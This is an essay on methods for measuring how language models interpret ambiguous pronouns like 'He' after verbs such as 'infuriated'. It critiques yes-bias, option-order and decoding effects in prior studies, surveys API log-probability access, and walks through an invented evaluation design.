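Both of these studies used characters of different genders and supplied no pronoun, so they mainly measured which character the models mention next. To measure the interpretation bias, the evaluator gives the model "John infuriated Bill. He" and records whom each continuation is about, as Lam and colleagues did with one of their prompts. If the evaluator samples the continuations at random from the model's distribution, the share about John directly estimates P(John | he), without assumptions about gender, names or the predictability of a particular ending.

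An evaluator can also estimate this quantity without supplying the pronoun. Suppose the invented model continues "John infuriated Bill." 1,000 times. On average, 700 continuations mention John first, 560 of them with "He", and 300 mention Bill first, 120 of them with "He". Of the 680 that begin with "He", 560 are about John, a proportion of 0.82, as before. The two procedures must agree apart from chance, because the model assigns the same probabilities to the words after "He" whether the evaluator or the model wrote it.

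Whether people's interpretation follows Bayes' rule is an empirical question, but when a language model continues plain text, the weak form of the Bayesian account holds by definition. The strong form, in which the verb affects whom the writer mentions but not whether the writer uses a pronoun, still needs testing. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that all its models used simpler forms, such as pronouns, more for subjects than for objects, but that the verb's bias did not affect the choice of form. This fits the strong form, although the paper cites recent experiments that did find such an effect in people.

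These calculations require random sampling, but Kankowski and colleagues used a procedure that tracked ten probable continuations at a time and favoured ones that differed from each other. They chose it because Sieker, Bott and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Bias*, had found that it brought models closer to human biases. The procedure may be good for producing readable text, but the resulting shares are not estimates of the model's probabilities. Choosing it because it makes models look more human also weakens the evidence that models have humanlike biases.

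Coding can distort the result too. Suppose 82 of 100 continuations are about John and 18 about Bill, but half of those about Bill are too vague to code. If the evaluator discards the vague ones, John's share rises from 0.82 to 82/91, or about 0.90. Reporting how many continuations were unclear for each verb helps readers judge how large this error could be.

Some continuations also make little sense. Huynh and colleagues removed repetition and offensive text from GPT-2's output, then had people rate how reasonable 1,000 of its explanations were on a five-point scale. Only 32% averaged at least 4. In one of the poor ones, a woman surprised a man because "he" had on a black suit and tie. "He" can only be the man, so the continuation counts as being about the object. But if the woman were a boy, most readers would take "he" to be the boy, and the same words would count as being about the subject.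 Mixed-gender and same-gender tests can therefore classify the same explanation differently, though better models should produce fewer such cases.

### Is asking necessary?

A model's bias in interpreting an ambiguous "He" can be measured by sampling the words it produces after the pronoun, since those words can show which man it refers to. This works on the original sentence, with two men and an ambiguous pronoun. Lam and colleagues are therefore wrong that a metalinguistic prompt is necessary, though they are right that the single probability P(he | context) can't show the interpretation.

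They count their continuation prompt as metalinguistic, but an instruction to continue the sentence asks for more text, not for a judgement about the pronoun, so the model needn't understand a question about subjects or reference. They could reply that a chat model has to be told to continue. Base models need no instruction, as Kankowski and colleagues' bare prompts show, and with an open chat model the evaluator can put the sentence at the start of the model's reply, much as Pasternak did with contexts for stress. Only a closed chat model that does not allow this needs the instruction, and even then the evaluator doesn't need its token probabilities.

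Asking is necessary if the evaluator wants to know what a model would tell a user who asks whom "He" refers to. It also takes much less work than sampling continuations. If the true share is 0.82, an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, and one from 1,000 has a standard error of 1.2 points. Somebody has to code all of those continuations for every sentence, whereas a yes/no question takes one short reply per sentence.

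## What do models say when asked whom the pronoun refers to?

When people read "John infuriated Bill. He …", they are more likely to take "He" to mean John than when the verb is "praised". They also favour the subject more when "He" is already there than when they are free to mention anyone. Lam and colleagues tested whether four instruction-tuned models show both patterns, and which prompt shows them most clearly. The models' answers looked most like people's with yes/no prompts. But "Yes" always meant the subject in those prompts, so a model that tends to say yes would seem to prefer the subject.

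### The questions

They used 137 subject-biased and 134 object-biased verbs. Nearly every verb appeared with one pair of men's names and one pair of women's names, which made 541 items. Each item had two versions. One stopped after a sentence such as "John infuriated Bill." and tested whom the model would mention next. The other added the pronoun and tested whom the model took it to refer to. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

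The table gives the central words of each prompt, with John as the subject.

| Prompt | Without a pronoun | With a pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | "who is more likely to be the subject of the next sentence?" | "who is more likely to be the referent of the pronoun?" |
| Yes/no | "judge whether the pronoun of the next sentence will refer to" John | "judge whether the pronoun refers to" John |
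| Continuation | "Please reasonably continue the sentence with one of the mentioned characters." | "Please reasonably continue the sentence following the pronoun." |

The binary-choice prompt, a kind of forced choice, then offered the two names. A fourth method reused the yes/no prompt but recorded the probability of "Yes" instead of the written answer. The models wrote their answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

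### Results by model and prompt

The verb effect is how much more often a model chooses the subject after subject-biased verbs than after object-biased ones. The asymmetry is how much more often it chooses the subject with a pronoun than without one. The table shows which of these effects the regressions of Lam and colleagues support. "Both" means a human-like verb effect and a human-like asymmetry.

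| Model | Binary choice | Continuation | Yes/no | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verb effect only with a pronoun | Verb effect only with a pronoun | Both | Both |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No test possible | Verb effect reversed | No test possible | No test possible |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Asymmetry only | Asymmetry only | Both | Both |
| GPT-4o | No test possible | Asymmetry, but verb effect reversed | Both | Asymmetry partly reversed |

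Qwen did worst. Without a pronoun, its answers were so uniform that no regression would fit. With a pronoun, a human-like verb effect is reported for Qwen in binary choice, but without a statistical test. When Qwen continued from the pronoun, it wrote about the subject slightly more often after object-biased verbs than after subject-biased ones, the opposite of the expected effect.

GPT-4o's answers to the binary-choice prompt were also too uniform to analyse, because it nearly always named the subject. If the subject's name came first in the list, this could be a preference for the first name. The paper doesn't mention swapping the names. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Correct-Detect*, but did not list the candidates because an early trial had shown an order bias.

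The evidence for some of the reversed effects that Lam and colleagues describe is weaker than they suggest. They write that Llama 8B reversed the verb effect in binary choice and continuation when there was no pronoun, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. They also report a verb effect for Llama 70B in binary choice that their own regression doesn't support. The reversal in GPT-4o's continuations is well supported. So is a reversal in Llama 8B's continuations, which, after object-biased verbs, were about the subject less often with a pronoun than without one.

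They conclude that model size matters, since the larger Llama did better than the smaller one. But the two Llamas come from different releases, and Qwen, with four times as many parameters as the smaller Llama, did worse than both Llamas.

### The best case

Llama 70B came closest to people with the yes/no prompt. The table compares the sizes of its effects, in percentage points, with those in people. It also gives the effects that the regressions imply for the probability of "Yes".

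| | Verb effect, no pronoun | Verb effect, pronoun | Asymmetry, subject-biased verbs | Asymmetry, object-biased verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.2 | 28.8 | 16.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama 70B, written answer | 19.4 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 70B, probability | 14 | 9 | 27 | 33 |
| Llama 8B, probability | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The asymmetry is about as large as in people, but the verb effect is less than half as large. Lam and colleagues call the match in the asymmetry an isolated case.

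They also stress that scoring by probability never gave the most human-like result, and they contrast this with Hu and Levy's finding that prompts closer to direct measurement do better. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the probability of "Yes" after a question is not a direct measurement. For Llama 70B, the written answer and the probability are two ways of measuring the same reply, and they give similar results.

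GPT-4o's recorded probabilities and its written answers can't both be right. Without a pronoun, the recorded probability of "Yes" averaged about 0.92. With that average, at most 16% of the items could have had a probability below one half, so greedy decoding should have produced "Yes" for at least 84% of them. GPT-4o wrote "Yes" for fewer than half. Perhaps the recorded number was the probability of whichever answer the model gave. Until someone clears this up, GPT-4o's odd results in the last column of the earlier table are not evidence about pronouns.

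### Why did continuation do so badly?

Continuation gave the least human-like results, even though it is the task that people did in the original experiments. Lam and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning narrows what a model writes and makes it less sensitive to a verb's bias. The German study by Kankowski and colleagues is evidence against this, because its tuned models continued sentences in a more human way than their base versions did. After "because", the tuned Mistral wrote about the object of verbs like "admire" 96.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for people.

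The German study fixed whether the continuation gave a cause or a consequence. Lam and colleagues left this open, but they ruled out continuing with "because" by telling the models to start a new sentence "rather than a clause". Two of the continuations they print describe what happened after the event, not why it happened. In one, Nick offends Steve and then decides to apologise. In the other, Zack divorces Paul, and an ambiguous "he" later moves to a new city.

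If GPT-4o mostly wrote consequences, we would expect a reversed verb effect for many of the verbs, because people's bias after "and so" is the reverse of their bias after "because". The reversal was large. For a typical item with a pronoun, the regression implies that GPT-4o wrote about the subject 49% of the time after subject-biased verbs and 95% after object-biased ones. This explanation fits verbs of feeling better than verbs like "praised", where the consequence may well be about the object. Sorting the continuations into causes and consequences would test it, and Lam and colleagues had already read every one.

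A model's knowledge of consequences can also be much worse than its knowledge of causes. Pepe and Hartshorne compared OLMo 2 13B with people on 1,484 sentences about causes and 501 about consequences. The model's biases correlated with people's at 0.77 for causes and 0.02 for consequences. If such a model wrote mainly consequences, its continuations would show almost no human-like bias, and an evaluator might conclude that it had none. But two of the base Llama models that Kankowski and colleagues tested distinguished the verb types after "and so" but not after "because", so consequences are not harder for every model.

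Greedy decoding also distorts the results. Without a pronoun, Llama 70B hardly ever continued with the subject, whatever the verb. The instruction to continue "with one of the mentioned characters" may have encouraged it to begin with a name, and writers mostly use names for the object. In the invented case from the previous section, "Bill" had a probability of 0.18 and "John" 0.14, even though the model mentioned John next 70% of the time. A model that had to begin with a name and always took the more probable one would write "Bill" every time. Random sampling would at least have produced the two names at similar rates.

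Discarded answers can't account for these results. Lam and colleagues excluded only 92 of Llama 8B's 1,082 continuations as unusable, and between 23 and 44 for each of the other models.

### What does a "yes" mean?

The yes/no prompt has a slot for one name, and Lam and colleagues counted every "yes" as a choice of the subject. They report no version with the object in that slot. The next table shows each model's percentage of "yes" answers for a typical item, calculated from their regressions. The raw percentages are less extreme, because some items were unusual.

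| Model | No pronoun, subject-biased | No pronoun, object-biased | Pronoun, subject-biased | Pronoun, object-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 54 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3 | 93 | 89 |

All three models count as having both human patterns with this prompt, but their answers have little in common. Llama 8B mostly answered no, even when asked whether "He" is John after "John infuriated Bill". Llama 70B mostly answered yes, even after "John praised Bill", where people lean towards Bill. GPT-4o switched from almost always no to almost always yes when the pronoun appeared. It counts as having the verb effect only because its answers differed by three or four points in the right direction.

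A general tendency to say yes can also shrink a verb effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to "He" being the subject after one verb and 0.46 after another, a difference of 29 points, as in people. If a bias makes the odds of "yes" eight times as high, these probabilities become 0.96 and 0.87, and the difference falls to 9 points. Llama 70B showed almost exactly this with a pronoun. The verb may therefore affect its interpretation as strongly as it affects people's, or much less, and we can't tell which from questions about the subject alone.

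The asymmetry is even less secure, because it compares answers to two different questions. If a model answers yes more readily about a pronoun in the text than about a sentence not yet written, it will seem to prefer the subject more when there is a pronoun. GPT-4o's jump from about 5% to about 90% looks more like an effect of this tendency than a change in its preference for John. Asking about Bill would help to settle this. If GPT-4o also answered no about Bill when there was no pronoun, its answers about John without a pronoun would show only that it tends not to answer yes when asked for a prediction.

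### A study that did reverse the question

Three of the same researchers had addressed this problem two years earlier. In *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments that Elyce Johnson and Jennifer Arnold had run on people. These experiments tested whether reading many stories in which a pronoun refers to the subject makes readers more likely to interpret a later pronoun as referring to the subject too.

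Each story was two sentences long and came with a yes/no question about the pronoun. The first stories were about a man and a woman, so it was clear whom the pronoun referred to. It was always the subject in one condition and always the object in another. Twelve of the later stories were about two people of the same gender, which made the pronoun ambiguous. The models were text-davinci-003 and FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google with 20 billion parameters. Each prompt included all the earlier stories and the model's answers.

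Half of the questions asked about the subject and half about the other character. This makes it possible to detect a tendency to say yes. If a model takes the pronoun as the subject in a share s of the stories and answers accordingly, it should say yes to s of the questions about the subject and 1 − s of the others. Its overall share of yes answers is then

½ × s + ½ × (1 − s) = ½

whatever s is. FLAN-UL2 said yes to every question about an ambiguous pronoun, and text-davinci-003 said yes 68% of the time. Under the later study's wording, FLAN-UL2's answers would have counted as a perfect preference for the subject. As it was, the researchers saw that its answers were useless and left it out of the analysis. FLAN-UL2 had also answered only 57% of the simple comprehension questions correctly, while text-davinci-003 got them all right.

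The yes-bias also affected text-davinci-003, which chose the subject more often when the question named the subject. But balanced questions let the researchers detect other effects despite this bias. In stories of the form "Ada talked with Eva", text-davinci-003 chose the subject more often after earlier stories about subjects, as people do. After stories about the other character, it never chose the subject when the question named the other character.

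With verbs of giving and receiving, this effect of earlier stories was weaker (p = 0.085). The model strongly preferred the person who ends up with the object, such as Eva in "Ada sent a letter to Eva", and stories that consistently favoured the giver didn't change this. Lam and colleagues infer that the model picks up patterns of grammatical position but not of meaning, though they allow that its preference for the receiver may have been too strong for a few stories to shift. When the question named the receiver, the model chose the receiver every time, so the test could not have shown an increase.

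Later models still have response biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, asking in some versions whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed it. Every configuration showed some bias towards a word, a position or a kind of verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias towards "no" of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but further tests showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever was proposed. These were moral questions, and the biases may be smaller when a question about a pronoun has a clear answer. When the pronoun is ambiguous, they could easily affect the response.

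### A pronoun in both questions

The yes/no prompt of Lam and colleagues has another flaw, which reversing the question would not fix. The prompt asks about "the pronoun of the next sentence" even when the story contains no pronoun, but the next-mention bias covers mentions by name as well as by pronoun. If someone is told there will be a pronoun and asked whom it will refer to, their answer has to reflect something much closer to the interpretation bias.

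In the invented case from the previous section, the model mentions John next with probability 0.70, and "He" refers to John with probability 0.82. The human experiment would find a difference of 12 points between the two tasks. But both yes/no questions given to the model mention a pronoun, so a model that understood them perfectly and reported its own biases should answer both on the basis of 0.82 and show no asymmetry. The match between Llama 70B and people is therefore a puzzle rather than a success. The asymmetry in people comes from speakers' habit of using pronouns for subjects, which can't explain a difference between these two questions.

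Some doubt remains, because "the pronoun of the next sentence" could also be an object, like "him" in "Bill shouted at him". But a model that read it this way would be answering yet another question. The binary-choice prompt avoids the problem by asking only who will be the subject of the next sentence. With that prompt, Llama 70B named the subject almost every time and showed no clear verb effect.

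Marklová and colleagues conclude from the study that models generally do not distinguish production from interpretation the way people do. The yes/no results can't support that conclusion either, because a model that gave the same answer to both questions would have been right to do so.

### Choosing the prompt that looks most human

Lam and colleagues used the same answers to test whether models resemble people and to find which prompts make them look most alike. If we keep the prompt that gives the most humanlike result, we assume that the model has the human bias and that the other prompts failed to reveal it. It is just as possible that the other prompts were right and that the yes/no prompt produced a resemblance by accident.

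Such accidents may not be rare. With hundreds of items, any consistent effect of a prompt's wording is likely to be statistically significant in one direction or the other. Suppose the verb effect and the asymmetry each had an independent, even chance of going in the same direction as in humans, for reasons unrelated to pronouns. A prompt would then show both human patterns a quarter of the time. With three independent prompts, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%.

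The yes/no prompt worked best for three of the four models, which supports the study because that much agreement would be surprising by chance. But a shared bias against answering yes about an unwritten sentence would produce the same asymmetry in all three. Such a bias would not explain the verb effect, which is the better evidence that the models respond to what the verbs mean.

People also never answered the yes/no question. The human figures come from story continuations, so the study compares a model's answers with people's writing. If people were asked whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" will refer to John, they might well show less asymmetry than they do in their writing, and the best match for Llama 70B would then disappear. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) acknowledges a similar gap. It gave models both next-token tests and prompts about ambiguous plurals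 but didn't try the prompts on people.

### Letting the model call a pronoun ambiguous

None of the prompts in that study let a model answer that the pronoun could refer to either person. Shore and colleagues included such an option when they gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment. The five answers ranged from "Definitely Chloe" through "Mostly ambiguous" to "Definitely Emma". People have a strong preference in about half of the 1,930 sentences. Some sentences involved implicit causality, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question."

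On the clearer sentences, GPT-4o named the expected person, with or without confidence, 79.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for people. Llama did so only 43.1% of the time, largely because it called so many of these sentences ambiguous. People chose "mostly ambiguous" more often when the sentence was unclear, but GPT-4o did so only slightly more often and Llama no more often. So GPT-4o's answers agreed with people's when a sentence strongly favoured one person, but were a poor guide to whether a sentence did so.

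The answers also depended on the characters' gender, although both characters in a sentence had the same gender. When only the exact expected answer counted, GPT-4o was right on 52.3% of the clearer sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women. People scored 52.9% and 49.1%. Lam and colleagues used both men's and women's names for their verbs but don't report results separately by gender.

### Models of 2026

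No study appears to have asked the leading models of 2026 about implicit causality and ambiguous pronouns, and some of this year's research on related questions still uses much older models. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, the oldest being GPT-2 XL, on how easily they link a phrase like "the metal furniture" to a chair mentioned many sentences earlier. Surprisal at the phrase often disagreed with the models' answers to a question about it. When the researchers varied distance and elapsed time in the story, surprisal followed the human pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but the accuracy of the answers followed it fully only in GPT-2 XL. Each experiment used only 16 to 19 stories, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

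*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann 2026) reports the closest test of current models. More than 40 model configurations and 73 people decided whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, a particular person or nobody in particular. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the people. Only one person beat the model, with 95.7%. Hartmann had removed the comments in which "they" was truly ambiguous, so every question had a correct answer. If the best current models failed the questions about John and Bill, it probably wouldn't be because they can't work out what a pronoun refers to. The result doesn't show which man they would choose when the pronoun could refer to either.

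## How should an evaluator choose a method and check it?

An evaluator will have to run the test to find out how a leading model of 2026 interprets "He" after "John infuriated Bill." The design depends mostly on five questions, which also apply to other judgements about language.

An evaluator can compare probabilities when the competing answers correspond to different strings, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". When "He" could refer to either of two characters, both readings share the same string. The evaluator then has to sample continuations, ask the model, or make one character a woman, which changes the item.

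An evaluator can get token probabilities from an open model. A commercial model may provide the probabilities of words in its reply, or only the reply.

Direct measurement is safer for base models and small tuned ones. Large tuned models often do better when asked in English, but the size at which asking becomes the better method varies between model families. An evaluator who has probabilities should try both methods on a few dozen pairs with undisputed answers before choosing. If a tuned model has an open base version, the base version's probabilities are worth reading too.

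The choice of method depends partly on whether the model would plausibly write the test text. If the sentences contain odd formatting or invented symbols, a forced-choice prompt is likely to work better than probabilities, as Pasternak found with random markers. Prompting doesn't help with rare words, because the model has to know them whichever method the evaluator uses.

The last question is whether the evaluator wants to learn what the model knows, what it tends to write, or what it will tell a user. An evaluator who wants to learn what it will tell a user should ask it, in words a user might choose, and can ignore the other four questions. One who wants to learn what it tends to write should read its probabilities or sample its text, because its answers don't predict these well. One who wants to learn what it knows should use both methods where possible. A model that succeeds by either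 method, with suitable controls, has probably learned something about the contrast, but failure by one method doesn't show that it hasn't.

### Which commercial models give probabilities?

OpenAI's interface can return log probabilities for the tokens of a model's own reply, along with up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position. However, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists no setting for scoring a sentence that the evaluator supplies. An evaluator can therefore compare P("Yes") with P("No") after a question but can't compare the probabilities of two whole sentences. If "No" is missing from the 20 tokens, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than the last listed token's.

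Whether log probabilities are available depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return log probabilities, but it would be wise to test a request before planning a study around them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that some models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 gave the probability of the chosen token but returned a server error if the request asked for two or more alternatives.

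Developers can also use Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities as ignored and the response field for them as always empty.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform, but newer models don't return them. One user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day and now returned an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a bug, and someone replied on Google's developer forum that it was intended for all 3.X models. Google's *Content generation parameters* had a section on log probabilities in December 2025 but not in July 2026. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini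 2.5 Flash, but since September 18, 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who were already using those models.

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Model | Token probabilities | Control over sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on the evaluator's own machine | All, including for supplied sentences | Full |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently for the reply, with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
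| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | None |
| Claude 4.7 and later, through OpenAI's software | None | Temperature fixed at 1, one reply per request |
| Gemini 3 | None | Google advises against changing it |
| Gemini 4 | Try a request first | None, one reply per request |

Google also tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove prefilled replies. An evaluator therefore can't start the model's reply with "John infuriated Bill. He" and let the model finish it, but has to instruct the model to continue the text.

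An open model's probabilities are a poor guide to what a particular closed model would answer. Song and colleagues found that even a model's own answers agreed only weakly with its probabilities, although large models' answers matched other large models' probabilities better than small models' answers matched small models' probabilities.

### Estimating a probability from repeated answers

Without token probabilities, an evaluator can send the same request many times and count the answers. If the true share of one answer is p and the evaluator collects n independent replies, the 95% margin of error is about

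1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

| Number of replies | Margin if the true share is 50% | Margin if it is 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

The formula does not work if all the replies are the same. In that case, a rough upper limit on the true share of the other answer is 3/n, where n is the number of replies, so 100 identical replies are compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

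The margin of error is larger for a difference between two verbs, because both shares are uncertain. With 100 replies for each verb, it is at most about 14 points, which would be small enough to detect a difference as large as the 29 points found in people.

Collecting more replies for one verb gives an evaluator no information about other verbs, so it is nearly always better to add verbs. Suppose the average share is 60% and the shares for individual verbs have a standard deviation of 20 points. If an evaluator collects 400 replies, 100 for each of four verbs, the average has a standard error of about 10 points. With ten replies for each of 40 verbs, the standard error is about 4 points.

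The counts also depend on temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program picks a token. At temperature T, a token's probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so at 0.5, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16. The counts estimate the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. Recent Claude models reject lower values, which suits this purpose. Google says that Gemini "manages its own sampling", so its counts describe what users will get but may not match the underlying distribution.

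Sampling can't replace string probability altogether. An evaluator needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a word with probability 0.001 at least once, and the probability of a whole sentence is usually many orders of magnitude smaller. Counting replies works for a choice between a few likely outcomes, such as "are" and "is" or John and Bill.

### The position of an option

Reversing the order of two answers can change which one a model favours, as it did for Llama with ambiguous Korean sentences.

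Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, found the same effect in a test of gender bias. They asked five open models with up to 20 billion parameters to fill the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The prompt offered a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and the researchers reversed their order in half of the trials. When the sentence stood alone, the order of the options generally predicted the model's choice better than the cultural stereotype of the person's role did. A study that used only one order would therefore have measured mostly the effect of order, not gender bias.

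To correct for the effect of option order, the evaluator should present two options in both orders equally often and average the results. With three options, three orders are enough to put each option in each position once. The evaluator should also report how often the choice changed with the order.

### The first token and the written answer

Wang and colleagues found that a model's first-token probabilities can favour a different answer from the one it writes. This mismatch has nearly vanished in some newer models, but an evaluator who reads first-token probabilities should still check for it. Generating 200 full replies and comparing each with the first-token answer takes little work. If all 200 agree, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1.5%.

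If they don't agree, it may help to end the prompt with words such as "My answer is" or to restrict the reply to a fixed list of answers. The list should include "unclear" if that would be a reasonable reply, because otherwise a model that would have called the pronoun ambiguous has to choose one of the men.

Models that reason before answering create a different version of this problem. The probability of the final answer now depends on the reasoning r that came before it:

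P(John) = Σ P(r) × P(John | r)

Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to John in 70% of runs and to Bill in 30%, and it then states its conclusion with near certainty. At the end of any one run, the probability of "John" will be close to 1 or close to 0, and neither value reflects the model's 70% preference for John. An evaluator who could read that probability would still have to repeat the whole run many times. GPT-6 Astra can't switch its reasoning off, so repeated answers are both the right measure and the only one available.

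### Wording and context

Kumar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's choice of pronoun stays the same when the surrounding text changes. They preceded the sentence about the mechanic with one that used a pronoun for the customer, for example by mentioning that "her" car would be ready in the morning. The customer's pronoun is irrelevant to the mechanic's gender, yet in all five models a feminine pronoun for the customer made a feminine pronoun for the mechanic more likely. In most of the models, the earlier pronoun became the best predictor of the choice.

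The models' apparent stereotypes mostly disappeared at the same time. With the sentence alone, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. After the extra sentence, only Llama 3.1 8B still showed a significant correlation, and only when the extra pronoun was masculine. Two unrelated sentences without pronouns usually had much smaller effects.

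A simple habit of repeating the last pronoun could explain some of this, but there is no standard correction for context, so evaluators have to control it. Kumar and colleagues tested whether each model's choices could have been fixed in advance and then merely shifted by the earlier pronoun. They could not have been for between 19% of sentence pairs (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 52% (Phi-4). This share also depends on the order of the options. For GPT OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% when it came second. Other researchers found the opposite habit in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to give the second person the other gender.

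Kumar and colleagues' result is a good reason to put each test item in a new conversation. An evaluator who asks about twenty stories in a row can't tell how much the first nineteen affected the last answer. However, the study used fairly small models and asked them to choose a pronoun, not to say whom one refers to. It also tested no people, who may be less consistent than the paper assumes.

It's best to word the question in several ways before seeing any results, and to report the results for every wording, not only the one that produced the most accurate or most humanlike answers.

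### One pronoun from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a closed model that doesn't provide token probabilities would answer a user who asked whom "He" refers to in "John infuriated Bill. He …". Both readings have the same wording, and the aim is to learn what the model tells users, so the evaluator asks the model. The results below are invented.

The question is "Who is 'He' more likely to be?", followed by the two names. A preference for the subject could be confused with a preference for the first option or for the name John, so the evaluator varies which name is the subject and which is listed first. This gives four versions, and the evaluator collects 100 replies to each, every one in a new conversation.

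| Sentence | First name offered | Replies naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| John infuriated Bill. He … | John | 95 |
| John infuriated Bill. He … | Bill | 74 |
| Bill infuriated John. He … | Bill | 92 |
| Bill infuriated John. He … | John | 62 |

The average is 81%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The subject's share is 94% when his name comes first in the list and 68% when it comes second, so an evaluator who had listed the names only in the order of the sentence would have overstated the preference by 13 points. The subject's share is also 7.5 points higher when he is John, but the margin of error for that difference is about as large, so it may be chance.

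To test whether the 81% depends on the verb, an evaluator can run the same four versions with "praised". These give 84%, 44%, 76% and 32%, an average of 59%. The 22-point difference is larger than its margin of about 6 points, so the model responds differently to these two verbs. A claim about subject-biased and object-biased verbs in general would need dozens of each.

Next comes the reversed question. The evaluator asks "Does 'He' refer to John?" and "Does 'He' refer to Bill?" about both "infuriated" sentences. The model says yes to 97% of the questions that name the subject and to 45% of those that name the other man. If it treated the two answers as alternatives and had no bias, these figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 142%. Assuming that the bias towards yes raises the log odds by the same amount in both cases, half the difference between them removes it:

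½ × [ ln(0.97/0.03) − ln(0.45/0.55) ] = ½ × (3.48 + 0.20) = 1.84

Log odds of 1.84 correspond to a share of 86%. Averaging the log odds of the four forced-choice results gives 85%, so the two formats agree after correction. If they had disagreed widely, the evaluator would have had no good reason to trust either.

The model might still misunderstand the question, so the evaluator adds control items with a known answer. "She" must refer to Mary in both "John infuriated Mary. She …" and "Mary infuriated John. She …", but Mary is the subject only in the second. The items use both "He" and "She" and both orders of the names, so the correct answer is the subject half the time and the first option half the time. A model that always named the subject would score 50%, but this one gets 198 of 200 right.

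Controls like these identify a model that can't do the task, as simple comprehension questions did with FLAN-UL2. But a model that scores well on them can still be biased in its answers about John and Bill, because a preference for the first option may have no effect when the answer is obvious and a large effect when it isn't. The evaluator therefore still needs to swap the order of the options.

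The evaluator then repeats the forced-choice test with three other wordings of the question.

| Wording | Subject after "infuriated" | Subject after "praised" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 59% | 22 |
| Second | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Third | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fourth | 58% | 39% | 19 |

The average for "infuriated" is now 75%. If we treat the four wordings as a random sample of the ways a user might ask, its margin of error is about 19 points, nearly five times the margin from sampling replies to one wording. Thousands more replies to the same four wordings would hardly reduce it. The difference between the verbs is about 21 points, with a margin of only 4, because each wording shifts the results for both verbs by a similar amount. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the model favours the subject more after "infuriated" than after "praised", but shouldn't report "81%"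 as the model's bias.

To find out whether the model resembles people, the evaluator has to ask people the same questions, in the same wordings and with both orders of the names. Each person should see only one version, since someone who sees the sentence again with the names swapped may guess the purpose. With 200 people and a result near 80%, the margin of error is between 5 and 6 points. Published figures from story continuations can't replace these answers, because writing a continuation is a different task. The evaluator can compare those figures with the model's own continuations, by having it continue the story from "He" and labelling whom each continuation is about.

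Those continuations may disagree with the answers. If the model names John in 81% of its answers but writes about him in only 60% of its continuations, neither figure is wrong. A company building a tool that explains documents to users needs the figure from the answers, while a researcher studying how the model tells stories needs the one from the continuations.
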